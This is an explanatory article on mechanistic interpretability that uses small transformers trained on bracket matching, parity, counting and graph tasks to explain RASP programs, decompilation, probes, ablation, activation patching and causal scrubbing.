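# Parity, bracket matching, counting and graph search as test cases for interpreting transformers

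## The tasks, and why knowing the task is not knowing the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the algorithm it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with behavioural study, which records only which outputs follow from which inputs. Most mechanistic interpretability research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots.

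Large language models are hard to interpret, so some researchers train small transformers on tasks whose correct answers are easy to compute, such as checking brackets or finding a route through a graph. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened interpreting a transformer to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and started with the simplest models they could. But a task with one correct answer usually allows several correct procedures, as well as some faulty ones that happen to give the right answers on the training data.

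### Six families of task

| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A B D D B B | 1 3 2 2 3 3 |
| Sparse parity | 1 1 0 0 1 0, where only positions 2, 3 and 5 matter | even |
| Balanced brackets | `(()())` | balanced |
| Path finding | links A→B, A→C, C→D; start at A, reach D | A C D |
| State tracking | order ABC; swap the first two, then swap the last two | BAC, then BCA |
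| Largest number | 12 47 30 5 | 47 (for the second-largest: 30, in third position) |

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) studies a counting problem called the histogram task. For each token (input symbol), the model must output how many times that token occurs in the sequence.

Sparse parity is the task of determining whether an odd or an even number of k hidden positions hold a 1. The model isn't given the positions and has to learn them from labelled examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write each bit as +1 or −1. If −1 represents a 1, the label is the product of the bits in the hidden set S, or χ_S(x) = ∏ x_i for i in S. On random inputs, the products for two different sets are uncorrelated. When k = 3, a guess with two of the three positions right therefore predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

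Bracket tasks come in two common versions. A classifier reads a whole string and labels it balanced or unbalanced. A predictor continues a string token by token. The string often has several types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, train predictors on Dyck-(k, m), the set of balanced strings with k bracket types and a nesting depth of at most m. In `([{}])` the depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. After `([{` the only legal closing bracket is `}`, which cannot be determined from depth alone.

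A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In path finding, the task is to produce a list of nodes that leads from a start to a goal. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies connectivity, the simpler problem of deciding whether a path exists.

In state tracking, the input is a series of updates and the model reports the state after each one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), each update reshuffles a fixed set of objects. This task is fairly general, because with five or more objects many other problems reduce to it, including evaluating Boolean expressions.

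Finding the largest number in a list is appealing as a test case partly because it seems trivial. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center, includes networks that must give the position of the second-largest number.

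### The parts of a transformer

Suppose a small transformer has to decide whether `(()())` balances. The string enters as six tokens, one per bracket, usually with a marker token at the start or the end. The model looks up a vector for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. From there on, each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. A layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP, so for each position

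vector after the layer = vector before + output of the heads + output of the MLP.

The final vector is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of every component in every layer, so researchers can ask what a single head contributed.

At the start, the vector at the third position of `(()())` encodes only that the token is `)` and that it is third. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. For each receiving position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions it can read, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and writes a transformed version into the stream at the receiving position. In many models, a causal mask restricts every head to the current position and earlier ones, so the third position can draw only on `(()`. Under this mask, only the last position can read the whole string, so Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can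 Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, read the output of their bracket classifiers from a marker placed after the last bracket.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (setting negative values to zero, for example) and multiplies the result by another matrix. This can turn a quantity into something like a yes-or-no flag.

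One way these parts could solve the problem is for a head in the first layer to spread its attention evenly over all the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1. For `(()())` the averages it writes at the six positions are 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/5 and 0. The MLP then flags any position where the average is negative, and here there are none. In the second layer, a head at the end marker checks for flags while another head copies the last average, which should be 0 if the brackets match. We cannot tell from a trained network's accuracy whether it works this way.

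### Two procedures for one string

A string of n brackets is balanced when o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j tokens. These conditions are part of the *task truth*, which is the correct output together with the variables that define it. The task truth does not depend on any trained network. The *mechanism* is the series of steps by which a particular trained network turns its input into its output, described in terms of that network's parts.

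At least two procedures apply the conditions correctly:

- **A running depth counter.** Start at 0, add 1 for every `(` and subtract 1 for every `)`. On `(()())` the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. It never drops below zero and it ends at zero, so the string balances.
- **Repeated deletion.** Remove every `(` that stands directly before a `)`, along with its partner, and repeat. On `(()())` the first pass removes the two inner pairs and leaves `()`. The next pass removes that too. Nothing remains, so the string balances.

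On the unbalanced string `())(()`, the counter reaches −1 at the third bracket, while deletion stops with `)(` left over. The two procedures give the same answer on every string, so testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them if both run perfectly.

Counting and deletion would look quite different inside a network. Counting produces a number at every position. Deletion never computes a depth, but it needs a record of which brackets remain and one pass for each level of nesting. Real networks do not run either procedure perfectly, so knowing which one a network uses would help a user predict which inputs it may get wrong. A transformer that carried out one deletion pass per layer would run out of layers on deeply nested strings. One that counted by averaging would more likely fail on long strings, where a single surplus bracket moves the average by only 1/n.

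### What trained networks do

A trained network may not have learned the task's rule. Li and colleagues showed this with 270 bracket classifiers. Half of their million training strings met both of the conditions above and the other half met neither, so a model could get every one right by checking only that the counts were equal. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but the brackets in the wrong order, like `())(()`. Many models rejected nearly all of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, but many others accepted nearly all of them. A small group judged them by the first bracket alone. Those models cannot have used that rule on the ordinary data, where it gets half of the unbalanced strings wrong. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Whether models with two or three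 layers learned it depended on the training settings and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights.

The training data also affect which rule a model learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the mix of training strings for the same task, which shifted the share of models that learned each rule. A model trained to check brackets can therefore score 99% without ever checking their order.

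Models that give the right answers can use different procedures. Li, Guo and Andreas found two mechanisms in networks that track reshuffled objects. Some networks combine neighbouring moves into larger and larger groups. Others first compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combine moves to determine which of the remaining orders is correct. Chance largely determines which mechanism a training run produces. For counting, Behrens and colleagues describe one strategy that compares tokens with each other and another that keeps a tally for the whole alphabet. In that case, the architecture strongly influences which strategy appears.

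Knowing the task does not guarantee agreement among the people doing the interpreting, either. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) recounts a case from group multiplication, in which a network learns to combine the elements of a finite algebraic structure. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm in 2023. A year later, Stander and colleagues revisited that interpretation and proposed a different one. Nobody disputed what the correct outputs were. Nor does a tiny network guarantee success: the largest AlgZoo model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, and a 432-parameter model for the second-largest number has so far resisted a full account. (Both are recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time, rather than transformers.)

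Researchers rely heavily on three tools to get from behaviour to mechanism. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a variable, such as the depth at the fourth bracket, from a network's activations. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a component, for example by forcing a head to spread its attention evenly, to see how the output changes. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value on another input and measures the effect. For example, the vector at the third position of `(()())` might be replaced with the one from `())(()`. A probe can show only that information is present, while ablation and patching test whether the network uses it, though all three can mislead.

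### Why use such tasks, and what they leave out

Training data is very easy to generate. Behrens and colleagues generated 10,000 new sequences for each of 500 rounds of training, so their models had little opportunity to succeed by memorising examples. The labels contain no errors unless a researcher introduces them.

More important for interpretability, a short program can compute every variable that defines the answer. For a string of brackets, Sharma and colleagues can calculate the depth, the distance between matching brackets and the bracket that must close next, and then look for each one inside the network. Nobody has a comparable list for a paragraph of English. The list makes a proposed mechanism much easier to test, but it can also lead a researcher who finds depth in the activations to conclude too quickly that the network runs a depth counter.

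The models are also small enough to examine completely. Sharma and colleagues used models with two layers, one head per layer, and between roughly 15,000 and 138,000 parameters. Gross and colleagues used a single layer with one head and no MLP. Their task takes four numbers with 64 possible values each, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and they could run a model on every one. Retraining also takes little compute. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which let them check whether an interpretation of one model held for the others. Most researchers could not do this for a large language model. Someone who wants certainty about the mechanism can even compile the weights from a program, as *Tracr* (2023) does, but the weights are then not learned through training.

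These tasks leave out much of what makes language models interesting. A bracket means the same thing wherever it occurs, unlike a word such as "bank". None of the tasks needs stored knowledge of the world. Barez and colleagues name retrieving facts as a common job of MLP layers in language models, so we learn little about that job from a mechanism for matching brackets. The tasks also leave out the effects of scale. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in isolation as models grow, and interpretable structure to be harder to find where nobody knows the possible rules in advance.

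The choice of task can also favour a particular kind of mechanism. Sharma and colleagues point out that their bracket models succeed by retrieving a single matching token, which may suit sharply focused attention. A task that requires combining several variables at once could well produce a more diffuse mechanism that is much harder to interpret.

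## Writing down candidate algorithms and extracting them from weights

To test whether a network counts brackets, researchers first need to know how attention heads and MLPs could implement counting. One way to find out is to write the algorithm in a language that allows only the operations a transformer can perform.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language and called it RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, numbered from 0), and builds new sequences of the same length. It has three basic operations:

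- An element-wise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.
- `select` compares every position with every other and marks the ones that each position should read. This corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to the head's output.

The program below, slightly simplified from one by Weiss and colleagues, compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far:

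```
1  prevs   = select(indices, indices, <=)
2  opens   = aggregate(prevs, indicator(tokens == "("))
3  closes  = aggregate(prevs, indicator(tokens == ")"))
4  balance = opens - closes
```

Line 1 marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. Line 2 puts a 1 at every opening bracket and a 0 everywhere else, then averages over the marked positions. The result is the fraction of opening brackets so far. Line 3 does the same for closing brackets, and line 4 subtracts one fraction from the other at each position. On `(()())` the program produces these values:

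| Sequence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| `balance` | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0 |

The last row contains the averages from the two-layer scheme in the previous section, and a few more lines of RASP can express that scheme's flags and final check. The full version by Weiss and colleagues handles two types of bracket that may interleave freely, so it accepts `([)]`. It needs two layers and three heads. A programmer can work out such sizes from the code, because each `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than anything it depends on. Two of them can share a head if they sit in the same layer and use the same selection, as lines 2 and 3 do. (RASP is also the language that *Tracr* compiles into weights.)

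RASP also cannot express some algorithms. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, so a programmer can write the repeated-deletion procedure only with a fixed number of passes.

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the sizes the programs required. On seven of the tasks, the best model reached at least 99.5% test accuracy. But the attention patterns clearly matched the written program on only one task, a histogram with a marker at the start, and partly matched on another, reversing a string. For sorting, the written program needs two layers, yet models with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was fairly uniform, which suggests that they counted how often each symbol occurred and used the counts to produce the sorted output. Counting works when the alphabet is small, whereas the written program can sort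 any alphabet.

### Constructions by hand

Researchers can also build candidate algorithms directly out of weights. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects techniques for doing this that had been scattered across many papers. An attention head can average everything so far, fetch the first token or look up a given position. An MLP can add, take the larger of two numbers, or compute any true-or-false function of a fixed number of bits. To study how a transformer might check brackets, a researcher can combine these parts and then look for the same parts in a trained model.

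The recipes come with conditions that affect how plausible a candidate algorithm is. An MLP computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate a test with a sharp threshold, such as whether a number is negative. The recipe for reading the previous token assumes an idealised form of attention that gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Some constructions need different weights for different maximum input lengths.

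A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, and may never reach the constructed ones. Weiss and colleagues trained models on three of their harder tasks, including sorting, with an extra penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. Those models learned similar patterns and scored above 99%, so transformers could run the written programs, although ordinary training had led to something else.

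Researchers want to know which candidate algorithms training tends to produce. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. The conjecture is about behaviour, so even where it holds, the model might not be running the short program.

### Models trained to be readable

The first attempts to learn RASP-like programs from data used modified transformers. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained models whose weights convert directly into Python. Each variable in these models has its own slot in the residual stream. The basic type of head compares one variable with another and copies a value from a single position, and each MLP is a lookup table. Each choice, such as which variable a head reads, starts as a blend of the options and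 gradually narrows to one during training.

The best programs scored above 99% on five of seven tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, but some were inelegant. One sorting program of about 300 lines relied on several rules of thumb, such as raising the score for 1 at early positions if the input contained a 1. Friedman and colleagues could often write perfect programs by hand that training failed to find under the same constraints.

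In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these models and found that the usual score, accuracy per token, overstated how well they performed. The best program for ranking symbols by frequency got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. A histogram program with a perfect test score failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The cause was visible in its code, which counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7 to output because the training data had never required that answer. After Lee and colleagues added larger counts to the training data, five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

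Even readable code can be hard to understand. The frequency-ranking programs were each more than 2,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. The approach also reveals little about how an ordinary transformer solves the same task. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this approach with a model called the Discrete Transformer.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

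*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage method that starts from transformers trained in the standard way.

The first rewrites the whole network as a program in a dialect called D-RASP, whose `aggregate` uses unequal weights as a real head does. The rewriting relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the first layer, each position's vector is E·t + P·p, where t records which token is there, p records the position, and E and P are learned matrices. A head's attention score between positions i and s is then

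score(i, s) = (E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tₛ + P·pₛ),

where Q and K are the head's own matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select`. The token-with-token term uses the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column per token, so a reader can look up how strongly one symbol attends to another. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the heads.

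Layer normalisation, a step in most transformers, complicates this. It rescales each vector by its own spread, so the scaling changes with the input and the sum no longer separates neatly. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed scaling, which is acceptable only if the model's answers barely change. If the replacement were perfect, the program would reproduce the network exactly, but its length would grow rapidly with the number of layers. A one-layer model with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines.

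The second stage prunes the program. Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection in the network, and closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. The training objective rewards closed gates and penalises any change in the model's output probabilities. Pruning begins with whole components and moves on to individual paths, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines. Different penalties give programs of different lengths.

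In the third stage, Huang and colleagues replace the remaining learned operations with simple ones from a library. A matrix might become "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position", and an MLP might become "keep only the largest entry". They accept a replacement only if the program still behaves enough like the model. Otherwise they simplify the matrix numerically, or study the MLP through sample inputs and outputs. Library operations replaced only 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs, so people still had to do much of the interpreting.

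Two scores measure the result. *Task accuracy* is the share of inputs on which every scored output is correct. *Match accuracy* is the share on which the program gives the same outputs as the original model, including its mistakes. A program that sorts every list correctly has a task accuracy of 100%, but it's a poor description of a model that sorts long lists badly. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy reaches 90% on inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the length of the longest training input.

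### Which models gave short programs

Huang and colleagues tried 11 algorithmic tasks and, for each, kept the model that performed best on long inputs. Eight of these models still worked on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and all eight could be decompiled. They included models for sorting, copying and finding the most frequent letter. For the most-frequent-letter task, both the 56-line and the 16-million-line starting points led to a three-line program that averages the tokens seen so far and outputs the letter with the largest share.

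The other three tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The models trained on these tasks did not generalise to long inputs and did not decompile. The addition model was right on only half of its inputs even at training length, so there may have been no proper algorithm to recover.

The results for formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) were more mixed. Of 17 models, 14 generalised to long strings, but the method could decompile only 9 of those. The other five had perfect accuracy on long strings but depended on layer normalisation, which the method has to simplify. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a simple algorithm.

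Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of one model for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Generalised, of 10 | Decompiled, of 10 | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
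| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting up from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Generalising and decompiling mostly go together, but in the last row two models decompiled although none generalised. In the table, "this task decompiles" can mean that anywhere from one model in ten to all of them decompiled.

A mechanism can also change during training. At step 3,300, one model copying strings with no repeated pairs located its position in the string by adding two attention scores, one for the current token and one for the token before it. Later in the same run, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable, and attention matched on that variable instead. The model copied long strings almost perfectly at both points, so the change was not visible in its accuracy.

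### A one-layer program for brackets

Among the formal languages were balanced strings with one type of bracket and a limited depth. At each point in the string, the model had to output every token that could legally come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. For a maximum depth of four, a one-layer model gave a four-line program that comes down to three steps:

```
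1  shares  = average of all tokens so far
2  scores  = MLP(shares)
3  allowed = scores > 0
```

Line 1 has no selection rule, so it averages evenly over all tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Line 2 is the MLP, which turns those shares into a score for each possible next token. Line 3 allows every token with a positive score.

This works because the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share of the average is the share of a single token. After `(()`, the shares are 2/4 opening, 1/4 closing and 1/4 marker. The surplus of opening over closing brackets is 1/4, equal to the marker's share, so the depth is 1. According to Huang and colleagues, the MLP allows an opening bracket when the surplus is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket when it is above zero, and the end of the string when it is exactly zero.

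The program matched the model on 99% of inputs. This strongly supports the first line, an even average that feeds an MLP, but gives weaker support for the three rules, because no library operation replaced the MLP. Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from the MLP's sampled inputs and outputs, and did not test a version of the program with the rules written in.

One layer was enough here, although Li and colleagues found no one-layer classifier that learned the nesting rule. Unlike those classifiers, this model was given only valid strings, so it needed the current depth but did not have to detect an earlier misplaced bracket.

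Small changes to the task also changed the outcome. At maximum depths of 2 and 12, the models gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights in the average, and the programs were longer. The model for depth 3 was perfect on long strings but did not decompile. Depth alone is not enough when there are several types of bracket, so a model needs attention that works more like a stack.

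## Testing a proposed mechanism

Suppose a transformer classifies bracket strings almost perfectly, and a researcher thinks it uses two components to do so. Component A checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Component B checks that the depth never drops below zero. The model answers "balanced" if the string passes both checks.

The table lists the six main ways to test an account like this one, roughly from weakest to strongest, with a grade for each.

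| Grade | Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching outputs | The proposed algorithm gives the same answers as the model, including its mistakes |
| 2 | Probe | The activations contain a variable from the account |
| 3 | Ablation | The model needs a particular component |
| 4 | Activation patching | A component carries a particular variable, and the output depends on it in the expected way |
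| 5 | Causal scrubbing | The whole account survives every swap it allows, with all the swaps made together |
| 6 | Calculation from the weights | A step follows from the network's own numbers for every input in a stated set |

Each grade applies to a single claim. For example, a researcher may have calculated an attention head's behavior from its weights (grade 6) but have only probe evidence about the next MLP (grade 2). The order of the grades is also approximate, since we learn less about the whole model from a calculation that covers one head than from a good scrubbing result.

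### Matching outputs

The simplest test compares the model's answers with those of the proposed algorithm. It can quickly rule out an account. For example, if the model accepts `())(()`, component B is not doing its proposed job. But the test rarely rules out all but one account, because different algorithms can give the same answers, as a depth counter and repeated deletion do on every string.

The model's mistakes, such as failures on very long or deeply nested strings, are more informative than its correct answers. An account is also more credible if it predicts the model's behaviour on kinds of input that nobody has tested yet, as Li and colleagues tried to do with their bracket classifiers.

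### Probes and untrained networks

To look for component A's variable, the researcher could record the model's activations on many strings and train a probe to predict whether the counts are equal. High accuracy does not show that the model uses this information, or even that training put it there. An untrained attention head may spread its attention fairly evenly and therefore average the brackets up to that point, which could let a probe recover the depth.

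*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can produce similar artefacts, but correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove all of them.

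In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. The paper then trained probes on 100 versions of BERT with different random weights. The probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than these at any layer. A random network still passes on information about which words are in a review, and a probe can learn to use it.

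The comparison gives a simple statistical test. With B random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This comparison takes little compute for the tiny transformers in these test cases, so there is little reason to omit it.

Some probe results survive the control, though they usually look smaller. When the researchers probed BERT for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. They also probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. A probe on the output of random layers explained about 38%, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in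 the word vectors.

The control has to fit the claim being tested. Randomising everything except the word vectors, as in the Pythia experiment, isolates what the later layers add. Randomising a single block tests that block's contribution, and shuffling the labels shows how well the probe can do by chance.

### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. If component A compares the counts, disabling it should mostly affect strings such as `((()()`, which only A can reject. It should have less effect on `())(()`, which B can reject without A.

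The result depends on how the researcher disables the component. Researchers often set its output to zero, but if the component always writes a value near 5 and later layers rely on that constant, this would break the model even though the component carries no information about the input. Replacing the output with its average avoids this problem. But if the component always writes either +1 or −1, the average may be 0, a value that later layers have never received.

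*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on a randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but it is unrelated to the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done without the component. Their replacement must carry no information about the input, and they hold the rest of the model fixed.

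A component can matter even if disabling it changes nothing, because other parts of the network may compensate. Researchers therefore also ablate everything except the proposed *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections. If the circuit still reproduces the behaviour, it is sufficient, but it may include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) removed 20% of the connections from two published circuits with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the full model.

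### Activation patching

Patching allows more specific predictions. The strings `(()())` and `())(()` both contain three brackets of each kind, but only the first keeps its depth at or above zero. If the researcher runs the model on the first string and replaces B's output with the output B produces on the second, the answer should change to "unbalanced". Replacing A's output instead should leave the answer unchanged.

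*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which such a prediction is correct, meaning that the model's answer after the swap matches the proposed algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. Replacing a component with the operation it supposedly performs gives similar evidence. Huang and colleagues did this when they simplified their decompiled programs.

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often patch only a single direction within an activation. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can create an illusion. The patch may activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the model works, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

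A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, u and v:

- u is +1 for balanced strings and −1 for unbalanced ones, but no later layer reads it.
- v is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers would respond if it changed.

The model gets its answer by some other route. A search for an effective direction to patch might settle on the diagonal, which mixes u and v equally. On a balanced string the activation is (1, 0), and its diagonal part is (½, ½). On an unbalanced string the activation is (−1, 0), with diagonal part (−½, −½). Swapping the second diagonal part into the first activation gives

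(1, 0) − (½, ½) + (−½, −½) = (0, −1).

Now v is −1, and the answer may flip. The patch controls the output through a pathway the model never uses on its own. Testing u and v separately would reveal the problem, because patching u has no effect and v never varies on ordinary inputs.

Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found by such a search can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is a reasonable defence if control is the goal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the steps the trained network takes to reach its answer.

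### Flexible mappings

Patching a direction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. To avoid this assumption, a researcher could train a nonlinear function that converts each activation into a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers between inputs, and convert the result back into an activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test meaningless if the function can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, provided that:

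- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for strings of tokens;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- each layer has activations that lead to every possible output;
- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The conversion function can itself carry out the algorithm. Since the layer retains everything about the input, the function can compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, then output an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer.

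The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues fitted a simple algorithm to Pythia language models with random weights, using a task where the model completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy at every model size they tried. They also reached more than 80% with a small untrained network on a task that involved comparing pairs of vectors.

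The obvious response is to restrict the function, for example to linear ones. The linear fit for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters improved roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, as one would hope if the test measures the model. But even linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. A linear test will also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the function should be.

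Another check is to test the mapping on new inputs. The nonlinear function performed badly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. For a bracket model, a researcher could train the mapping on some nesting patterns and test it on others, then repeat the procedure on untrained networks. A score of 99% without either check would be weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

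### Causal scrubbing step by step

Patching usually tests one or two components at a time. Causal scrubbing tests the whole account by making all the replacements it allows, at every level, in the same run. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before. The procedure has six steps:

1. **State the hypothesis as a graph.** In the bracket example, one node is "are the counts equal?", another is "does the depth stay at or above zero?", and both feed into "is the string balanced?".
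2. **Map each node to a part of the model.** The nodes for counts and depth correspond to components A and B. The hypothesis treats every part without a node as irrelevant.
3. **Choose a reference input at random.** Its correct answer is the one that the scrubbed model should give.
4. **Work backwards from the output and replace activations.** For each part that has a node, choose a random input on which the node has the same value as on the reference input, and use the part's activation from that input. For the irrelevant parts, use activations from any random input.
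5. **Repeat the replacement inside each part** if the hypothesis also describes how that part gets its value.
6. **Run the model with these activations and measure its loss**, then average over many reference inputs. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions and is largest for confident mistakes.

One run might use the following strings:

| Role | String | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | `(()())` | Chosen at random; the correct answer is "balanced" |
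| Source for A | `())(()` | The counts are equal, as in the reference |
| Source for B | `((()()` | The depth never drops below zero, as in the reference |
| Source for everything else | `)))()(` | Any string will do |

None of the three source strings is balanced. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "balanced", because it receives one activation that means "equal counts" and another that means "never below zero".

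Now suppose the researcher adds that A gets its answer from an earlier head, which computes the share of opening brackets. To compute A's activation on `())(()`, the procedure takes that head's output from yet another string in which half the brackets are opening ones, such as `)))(((`. A's remaining inputs come from a random string. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, which makes the test harder to pass, so a high score for a vague account may be less impressive than a lower score for a precise one.

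The mapping in step 2 records only which node goes with which part, not how an activation represents "equal counts". Scrubbing tests whether activations with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable, which is weaker than showing what each one means.

What causal scrubbing can distinguish depends on the data. In Li and colleagues' training strings, equal counts always came with correct nesting. The hypothesis that a component checks the counts therefore allows exactly the same swaps as the hypothesis that it checks the nesting rule, so scrubbing cannot tell them apart. Adding strings like `())(()`, which have equal counts but incorrect nesting, would separate them.

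Scrubbing also requires the swapped inputs to match exactly on the relevant value. If a component represents a continuous quantity, two inputs with nearly the same value do not qualify, even though swapping them would be a sensible test. If no other input in the data shares the value, no swap is possible.

### What the score means

Researchers usually report the result as the percentage of *loss recovered*:

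loss recovered = 100% × (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model).

L_model is the loss of the original model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements. L_baseline is the loss at which the proposed mechanism counts as explaining nothing. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%.

The baseline can change the score enormously. Suppose half the strings are balanced and the model's loss is almost 0. Always giving each answer a probability of 50% produces a loss of about 0.69. Shuffling the correct answers while keeping the model's confident predictions might produce a loss of 4, because confident mistakes are so costly. If the scrubbed loss is 1, the two baselines give

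- shuffled answers: (4 − 1) / 4 = 75%;
- constant guess: (0.69 − 1) / 0.69 ≈ −45%.

Redwood Research used shuffled answers as the baseline for its percentage score. Its most detailed account of a bracket checker scored 72%, although the scrubbed model had a higher loss than a constant guess. Such an account may still be partly right, since the scrubbed model could be overconfident but correct more often than chance. A percentage is nearly meaningless without its baseline, and it's safer to report the raw losses as well.

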